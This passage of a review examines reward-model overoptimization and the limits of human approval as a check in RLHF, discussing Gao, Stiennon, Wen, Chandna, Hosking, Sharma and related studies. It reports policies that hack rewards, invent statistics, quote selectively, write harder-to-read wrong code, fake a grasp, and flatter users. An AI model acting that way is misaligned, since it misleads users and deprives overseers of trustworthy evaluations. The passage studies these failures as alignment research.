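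Policy size had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and thought the larger one might exploit the proxy's faults sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This evidence is limited because it covers only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a 2026 review of how alignment problems change with scale, cites work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues expected. That work used methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model.

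### The same pattern with human raters

Two years before the gold-model experiments, a team at OpenAI had seen the same rise and fall when people judged the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

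Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries more. Under heavier optimization, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences. New human judgments revealed the reward model's fault, as the gold model's scores did in the later experiments.

Training on approval had also brought large gains before that point. In the project's main results, labelers preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback over the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

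Stiennon and colleagues also tracked ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE matched labelers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models. On summaries from the feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, even though that model had not been trained on ROUGE. Perhaps the remaining differences between good summaries had little to do with shared wording. A measure kept out of training may therefore still fail on the trained model's outputs.

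### Overfitting and overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues describe the falling curve as overfitting in its caption, and many people use "overfitting" and "overoptimization" interchangeably. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. In overfitting, the proxy is a score on a finite set of examples, and the goal is the same score on all other examples. In overoptimization as they study it, the proxy and the goal are different scores, and would be even with unlimited prompts. Testing on new prompts therefore reveals overfitting, but overoptimization shows up only when the original judge evaluates the responses.

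A reward model can also overfit by learning accidental patterns in its training comparisons, and it will then do badly on held-out comparisons. But held-out comparisons usually involve responses from the starting policy, so a reward model can predict them accurately and still be badly wrong about the responses that a heavily optimized policy produces.

It is therefore unclear how well such accuracy predicts resistance to optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal losses on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. They also checked whether small data sets failed only because training on them was short. Guessing would give a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different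 comparisons gave 0.655, so the proxies had needed new judgments.

### Errors in the judge's own labels

The gold model cannot be wrong in these experiments, because its score defines what counts as good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Real labelers may choose options that only appear to match what they want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, for example, a simulated robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. This kind of overoptimization comes from a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, so experiments that treat the labels as the truth cannot detect it.

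The curves measure how far R-train departs from R-human. They are good evidence that asking the same judge again will expose a flawed reward model, which supports using approval as a check. But the case against using approval as both target and check depends on the gap between R-human and R*, and the curves provide no evidence about that gap.

One of the paper's sample outputs shows what the missing gap might look like. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose as the number of candidates grew.

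| Candidates | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with winds full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole that someone drills into rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores the tornado above the sponge, which is the correct answer, while the gold model ranks those two correctly. But the gold model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so the experiment has to count choosing the pothole over the sponge as an improvement. Scores for single questions are noisier than the averages behind the fitted curves, so this example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

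Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. Their gold model and proxies shared an architecture, and if they also shared some errors, the gold score would fall less than human ratings of the same responses. Stiennon and colleagues' result relies on human judgments, so it avoids this problem but can still reflect errors that people share. To reduce such errors, they trained the labelers and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. In an earlier project, labelers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

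### Relabelling during training

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of training in rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model before each one. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round contributes

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k rounds gives

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first term is the result without relabelling, so the predicted gain is βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 as before, and a distance of 4.5, one round gives a gold score of 1.8, two give 3.0 and four give 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the third and fourth rounds together add only as much as the second alone.

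Gao and colleagues calculated this prediction but did not test it experimentally. Taken literally, it implies that a developer could start afresh after each peak and gain another 1.8 each time, without limit, but Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an analysis with a compatible result, in which retraining reward models on updated human feedback slowed overoptimization but helped less with each iteration.

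Stiennon and colleagues did something similar in practice. The training data for their next reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies they had optimized against the old one. These comparisons teach the new model to give low scores to the tricks that worked on its predecessor, provided that the labelers disliked them. If a trick also worked on the labelers, the comparisons would teach the new model to score it highly.

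### Ensembles of reward models

Relabelling takes more human work, so researchers can instead train several reward models on the existing comparisons and distrust any score on which the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

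They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. For example, suppose four proxies score a response at about 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 4, while all five score a second response at 1.4. The averages are 1.6 and 1.4, so averaging picks the first response. The lowest scores are about 1 and 1.4, so taking the lowest score picks the second. Subtracting half the variance also picks the second, because it lowers the first response's score to about 0.9.

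Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either of the two cautious methods when they used best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. Plain averaging overoptimized when the labels were noisy. The final gold score improved on the average result from a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

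These gains are large for a method that takes little compute. But the proxies in an ensemble share a pretrained model and a set of labels, and when all five make the same mistake there is no disagreement to penalize. As the title of a later study by Eisenstein and others puts it, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Errors in the judge's own labels are a worse problem because every proxy has learned from them, so a confident wrong answer that persuades the judge could receive high scores from all five.

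### How much the KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs. In the runs where they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but its gold score did not measurably change. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

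Stopping training early helps if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy score does not show when the judge's score peaks, so someone has to consult the judge during training, and the judge's verdicts then influence development. A developer who used raters to choose the stopping point would need a different check to confirm that choice.

Coste and colleagues needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with a single reward model, which considerably lowered the final gold score. With a cautious ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, and the score did not drop notably.

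The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so from their theorem on heavy-tailed error one might expect no overoptimization. They think the most likely reason Gao and colleagues saw it anyway is that the size of a reward model's error depends on the true value of the response.

They give an example in which the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality, yet stricter selection can lower the average true value of the selected responses. True value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exactly right about responses with true values above 1 or below −1, but its error has a variance of 4 for the middling ones. A proxy score above 4 can therefore come from a response whose true value is above 4 or from a middling one with a large positive error. Among responses that score above 4, the middling ones outnumber the others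 by more than 500 to 1, so the average true value is only about 0.3. Responses that score above 1 average about 0.7, and no cutoff brings the average above 1.

Kwa and colleagues allow for other explanations. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. They argue that, whichever explanation is right, the KL penalty alone cannot account for how well RLHF has worked.

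### Results with newer models

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 repeat the gold-model design with Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of the amount of data, for which the 2022 experiments had found no clean law. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

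They predicted from theory that the gain would grow roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning compares training to picking the largest of many random numbers. The expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(2 log n), and comparisons carry information only about the responses in them. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. A developer who doubled the number of comparisons could afford to increase K by only about 0.7.

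The formula fitted the peaks very well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so those data hardly distinguish the two. The tests favoured the square-root formula for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues did not test it with human preferences or by training a policy, and they suggest both as next steps.

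Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models are judges that read two stories and write a verdict. Some give only the verdict, and others reason in text first. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled the comparisons that trained the smaller judges.

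On held-out pairs of human-written stories, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did, at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judges trained policies that the gold judge rated higher at their peak. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues note that studies from 2024 and 2025 had already found that accuracy on fixed comparisons poorly predicts training results. These findings count against a 2022 suggestion that held-out loss might determine how robust a reward model is, although the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

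Here too, the gold rating rose and then fell. With a reasoning judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, it climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501 by the end of the run. A policy whose judge had received no special training finished higher, at 542. Larger policies under the reasoning judge also peaked sooner, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and about step 320 for 4 billion. This appears to differ from the 2022 finding on policy size, but the two may not conflict, because training steps and KL divergence are different scales. Weaker regularization generally led to higher gold ratings over the range tested, which suggests that the stronger settings had stopped the policy well short of its peak.

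Raychev and colleagues also found that, in one setting, the gold judge rated the answer-only policy's stories highly at the policy's peak even though 94% of them began with the same line. They then showed a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model and had supplied the training labels for all the other judges, so part of the advantage in its scores may have come from a preference it shared with them.

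## Experiments comparing raters' approval with correct answers

In the gold-model experiments, the judge was right by definition. To find out how often human judges are wrong, and whether training makes them wrong more often, researchers need tasks whose answers don't depend on anyone's approval.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to choose between pairs of short clips. In one simple case, a simulated hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball by placing its gripper between the camera and the ball, according to *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post about the work.

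Even careful evaluators could have made this mistake, because they watched a flat picture from one angle, and from that angle a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it. A second camera would have shown the difference. OpenAI dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which gave the evaluators better visual cues.

The hand is an example of rater exploitation, which means gaining approval through raters' mistakes or blind spots, whether or not the model represents that it is doing so. One anecdote shows that this can happen, but not how often. It is also easier to notice that the hand isn't holding the ball than to find the flaw in a bad argument about a long story.

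### Two tasks with answer keys

Wen and colleagues measured the effect in language models on two tasks where they could determine R*, the true objective, without asking their raters. The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Three to five people with no time limit had chosen the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most popular wrong one, so a policy that guessed would be right half the time. The policy had to pick one of the two and argue for it.

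The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For the reading task, they trained policies on rewards from two models. One was a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The other was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better reply.

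The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters check programs instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the policy was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

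The evaluators who judged the finished policies were better than average raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming they hired 20 annotators, most of them college students, and kept 10, all with Python experience. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF.

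### Approval, errors and false positives

Evaluators stated their confidence that each output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. On 250 questions per task, approval rose under all three rewards while correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates would be comparable.

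| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators' error rate was above the 50% expected from tossing a coin, even though they could read the story and were paid extra for correct judgments.

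The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. An evaluator can err by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. If the number of right outputs stays the same, the increase in wrong outputs approved equals half the sum of the increases in approval and in the error rate. For programming, that is about 14 more wrong programs approved out of every 100, and no more right ones. On the reading task, evaluators approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one with the general reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones with the task-specific reward. Practically all the gain in approval therefore came from wrong outputs, although these numbers are approximate because correctness did shift slightly.

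This limits how much anyone can learn from an approval. If half of the answers to the reading questions are right and evaluators approve all of the right ones, an approved answer would be right at most 68% of the time before training on the general reward and at most 59% after. The second figure is only 9 percentage points above the 50% that someone would get by ignoring the evaluators.

The timings count against the explanation that evaluators tried less hard with the trained policy's outputs, perhaps because those outputs looked more polished. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both policies. On programs by the trained policy, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones.

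The result held for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. With the general reward, 76% of evaluators made more errors on the trained policy's outputs than on the starting policy's, compared with 71% for the task-specific reward and 90% for programming. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the reading experiments), as expected with only ten evaluators.

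The evaluators' time limits matter a good deal because, for the reading task, R* is itself a human judgment, made by several people with no time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens to hurried judgment and provides little evidence about careful judgment. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the skill of their evaluators, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much the evaluators would have benefited from more time or expertise.

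### Training on correctness instead

To check whether any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have made the outputs more misleading, Wen and colleagues trained policies on R*. This rewarded the policy only for choosing the right answer on the reading task, and only for passing all the tests on the programming task. Evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. This supports the view that the flaws in the original rewards caused the worse results.

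Approval, however, rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the policy often gave a correct answer with an unconvincing explanation, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A developer who relied on their approval would have missed a real improvement here, and in the main experiments would have recorded one that had not happened.

The programming evaluators did better with the policy trained on R*. They became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched whether the programs were correct. This may be because an evaluator can run a working program and see the correct output, while someone judging an answer about a story has to rely on its explanation.

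### What made wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues found that the policy invented evidence even before RLHF, but those inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. After training, the inventions looked relevant. In one case the policy supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In other cases the policy quoted real passages selectively, which can mislead even an evaluator who looks up the quotations.

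The arguments also became more consistent. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. The trained policy defended the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

Consistency and relevant evidence are usually signs of a good answer, so it is understandable that a reward model scores them highly. But like the forty citations, they are much weaker signs once training has rewarded them.

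Wrong programs changed in a similar way. They contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Their logic was also more complicated and split into fewer functions, which made them harder to follow, so evaluators resorted to running tests. In one example, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained policy's program passed 26.8%. The first program's clear layout let the evaluator see its fault, but the second program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

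The policy never had access to those tests. Its reward came from two easy APPS tests, but it also became better at passing other easy tests that evaluators came up with. This answers the earlier question of whether a trick that works on the training reward can also work on people. It did here because people's checks were much like the tests used for the reward.

### The critique of the training set-up

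Wen and colleagues presented their result as unintended. Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance through prompts or training examples, but they described the misleading behavior in their own study as the kind that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that description.

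They had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward, they got the same training curves, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat. But each trained policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting policy supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time. When the correct answers are split evenly between two options, a policy that always gives the same letter is right half the time without reading anything.

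Chandna and colleagues then found in the code that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, though the average story has about 5,000. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. In about 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o's answer was no. It answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its estimate is probably close.

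The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but none of the story. It could judge whether an argument sounded plausible, but it could not check a quotation or notice an invented event. It could therefore seldom have recognized the right answer, even on the rare occasions when the policy could work it out.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention any of this, which is not quite right, because an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the list also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader would reasonably have assumed the list was abbreviated.

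To see how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories. They used Llama 3.1 because the stories were too long for Llama 2, the older model that Wen and colleagues had used. They also asked the policy to reason before it answered, and gave the reward model more detailed instructions for judging arguments. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so on this measure the policy was gaining approval by answering correctly.

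The model, the instructions and the access to the story had all changed at once, so they ran another version that restored only the original restrictions on the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounts for much of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had with Llama 2, so the choice of model or the instructions must also have contributed to the original reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). This is hard to reconcile with the critique's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible.

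Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, so they count this last run as free of it. That definition is too narrow for judging how well raters work as a check. Wen and colleagues' central finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, and a policy whose accuracy stays at chance can still become more persuasive. Only human evaluators could show whether the policy in this run became more persuasive.

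### What the critique did not test

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward, and used no human evaluators. They think the reading experiment with the task-specific reward has the same weakness, since its reward model was also trained and used without the stories, but they did not rerun it. They cite a tight academic budget, and each run with full stories occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

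Chandna and colleagues have a weaker case against the programming result. The code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the researchers would be somewhat surprised if these limits caused most of the effect on evaluators.

They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. But they object that the experiment gives little idea of how strong the incentive is in a standard pipeline with hired raters.

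### The reply from the original team

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They now describe the work as a model organism, an example of a problem built for study. They still call the effect on human evaluators unintended because they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or directly rewarded deception. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They left the story out of the reward model's input to represent people with too little time to check a long document.

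The comparison with hurried readers is only partly convincing. The evaluators had three minutes and the whole story, so they could at least search for a quotation, but the reward model never received the story. A developer who noticed this would normally treat it as a bug. The term "model organism" is also hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier claim to have studied standard practice.

Still, people often approve claims without opening the source. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to score plausible arguments highly even if it had access to the source. The reply is therefore right that this situation occurs in practice, though the experiment made it more extreme than most real cases.

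Much of the disagreement is about intention, which both sides consider important because it determines whether the paper did something new. Intention matters less here because if evaluators approve 70% of a policy's wrong answers, their approval is poor evidence that an answer is correct, regardless of whether the developers planned the flaw in the reward, overlooked it or copied it from the raters.

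### When being right can win approval

The code faults affected how Wen and colleagues trained the policies, not how people judged them. The evaluators had complete stories and didn't know which policy they were judging, and their false positive rates rose by about 24 points. So the study is still good evidence that a policy trained against a judge who can't check the facts may also mislead people who can, at least when they are short of time. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

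A policy could have earned more reward by being right more often or by making its answers more convincing, whether or not they were right. This distinction helps make sense of the results of the different runs.

| Run | Could the policy work out the right answer? | Did the reward depend on it? | Correctness | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, original rewards | Seldom | Hardly | Flat | Up by about 24 points |
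| Reading, full stories | Usually | To some extent | 49% → 72% | Not measured |
| Programming, two easy tests | Sometimes | Only on easy cases | Flat | Up by 18 points |
| Programming, all tests | Sometimes | Yes | Rose | Rose much less |

In the original reading runs, correct answers barely increased the policy's reward and were usually impossible to produce. With full stories, the policy could produce correct answers, the reward model could identify them at least some of the time, and accuracy rose by 23 points. The programming runs show that the ability to do better work isn't enough. A program that handled every case received no more reward than one that passed two easy tests, so training did not favor handling the hard cases until the reward included them.

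Raters may therefore remain more useful as a check where they can recognize a right answer and the policy can produce one. They are most likely to lose that usefulness where the work is too hard for the policy, the raters or both, which includes many of the tasks for which a developer would most like an independent check. The four rows also differ in other ways, including the model and the instructions, so this is only a hypothesis that fits the results. Neither team set out to test it.

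A rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that raters have remained a good check. Suppose that the rerun with full stories had included human evaluators, and that they approved 70% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones before training, then 85% and 70% afterwards. (These rates are invented, though the two for wrong answers are close to those that Wen and colleagues measured.) An approved answer would be right 59% of the time before training and 76% afterwards, so users would be better off. But approval would become less informative even though the policy had improved. Knowing that an evaluator had approved an answer would raise the chance that it was right by 10 points before training, from 49% to 59%, and by only 4 points afterwards, from 72% to 76%.

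This is the same trade-off as training on a test that also raises the base rate. Chandna and colleagues measured the base rate, and Wen and colleagues measured how the test changed, but in different training runs. Measuring both in the same run would require human evaluators to judge the policy trained on full stories.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Both teams studied what training does to a policy. The argument also requires that a change in the response can cause raters to make errors in a consistent direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this without training a model. They added hidden instructions to the prompts of several chat models, asking them to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response. Their instructions allowed them to look facts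 up and told them to use Wikipedia or Google.

Hosking and colleagues also carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding those where the model refused to answer.

| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
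| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Of the three tones, the researchers found the most factual errors in assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Anyone who used the crowdworkers' figures to choose a tone would have picked the least accurate one. A policy can cause this error just by producing assertive responses.

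Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings, which serve as the answer key, are not strictly unbiased. People who expect an assertive tone to hide errors may look harder for errors in assertive responses. Besides differing in tone, cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers noticed a larger share of those errors.

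A separate group rated the overall quality of model outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In the first part of the study, which used responses without the added instructions, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Since crowdworkers marked the errors and probably missed many, the smaller effect of errors may reflect what people notice as much as what they care about.

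Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the facts in them were no worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters let a first impression influence their other judgments. If so, a policy that makes a better first impression could score higher on every item of a detailed questionnaire, so replacing one overall score with ten specific ones would not give ten independent checks.

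In an experiment that varied the tone of answers, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that sounding assertive raises an answer's score, since better answers may also sound more assertive. But a reward model trained on such scores could still learn to favour an assertive style.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF has this effect. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning, sounded the least assertive. The two models differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. But the result for Command 52B suggests that raters will give high scores to a less assertive model if its answers are good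 enough.

Hosking and colleagues propose, as a partial remedy, using annotators who are selected, trained and given incentives. The evaluators in the reading experiments were selected and trained, and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. They still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF.

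## Sycophancy in preference data and in models trained on user feedback

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is a direct test of the case against using approval as both training target and validation check, because the person who approves the answer is also the person it flatters. A rater misled by a bad argument about a story could change their verdict after reading the story more slowly. But a user who is proud of a weak poem will probably approve of a model's praise for it, however often a developer asks. Surveying thousands of users doesn't help if each one judges praise for their own poem. An independent check needs a judge with no stake in the answer, or a fact that doesn't depend on what the user believes.

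### Measuring sycophancy in assistants

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They kept each task the same and changed only what the user revealed about their own opinion.

| Form | What the user says | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | That they like, dislike or wrote a poem, argument or mathematical solution | Feedback that becomes more positive or negative to match |
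| Are you sure? | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Apologizing for a correct answer, or replacing it with a wrong one |
| Answer | That they think a particular answer is right, but are really not sure | Accuracy that changes with the suggestion |
| Mimicry | That a famous poem is by the wrong poet | An analysis that repeats the mistake without correcting it |

All five assistants showed these behaviours to some extent. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The mimicry test used only poems that the assistants attributed correctly when asked, so ignorance can't explain the errors. How a model should respond to a challenge is less clear, since a user's doubt is sometimes good evidence of a mistake.

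### What the comparisons reward

To find out whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from those labels. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

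Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias in any one comparison was small.

The researchers also built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and one response, the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, agreed with it persuasively. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments, scored this response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The bare corrections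 may therefore have scored poorly largely because they lacked detail.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging responses to other people's misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their errors came from being persuaded or from sharing the misconception, not from being flattered. The experiment did not measure how the users themselves would have chosen.

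### Forms of sycophancy that did not grow

Sharma and colleagues found that optimization increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, although a slight preference for agreement among raters might be expected to increase them all. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. Mimicry moved in opposite directions under the same reward model, but the starting models and prompts also differed.

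Optimizing against a reward model can reduce sycophancy and still leave more of it than necessary. The researchers made a second scorer by adding a request for truthful responses to the conversation given to the reward model. Best-of-n sampling with this scorer consistently gave less sycophantic responses. They also instructed a model to be sycophantic and selected the best of its 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. The ordinary reward model still picked a sycophantic response for about 75% of the misconceptions. A perfect judge would have picked one for about 25% of them, because the samples for those misconceptions seldom included a truthful response.

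### How a small bias becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a bias in comparisons worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct it. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the same average over the corrections, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum of RLHF, the share that agrees changes by

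p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting policy almost always corrects the user, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, so there is little sycophancy for training to amplify.

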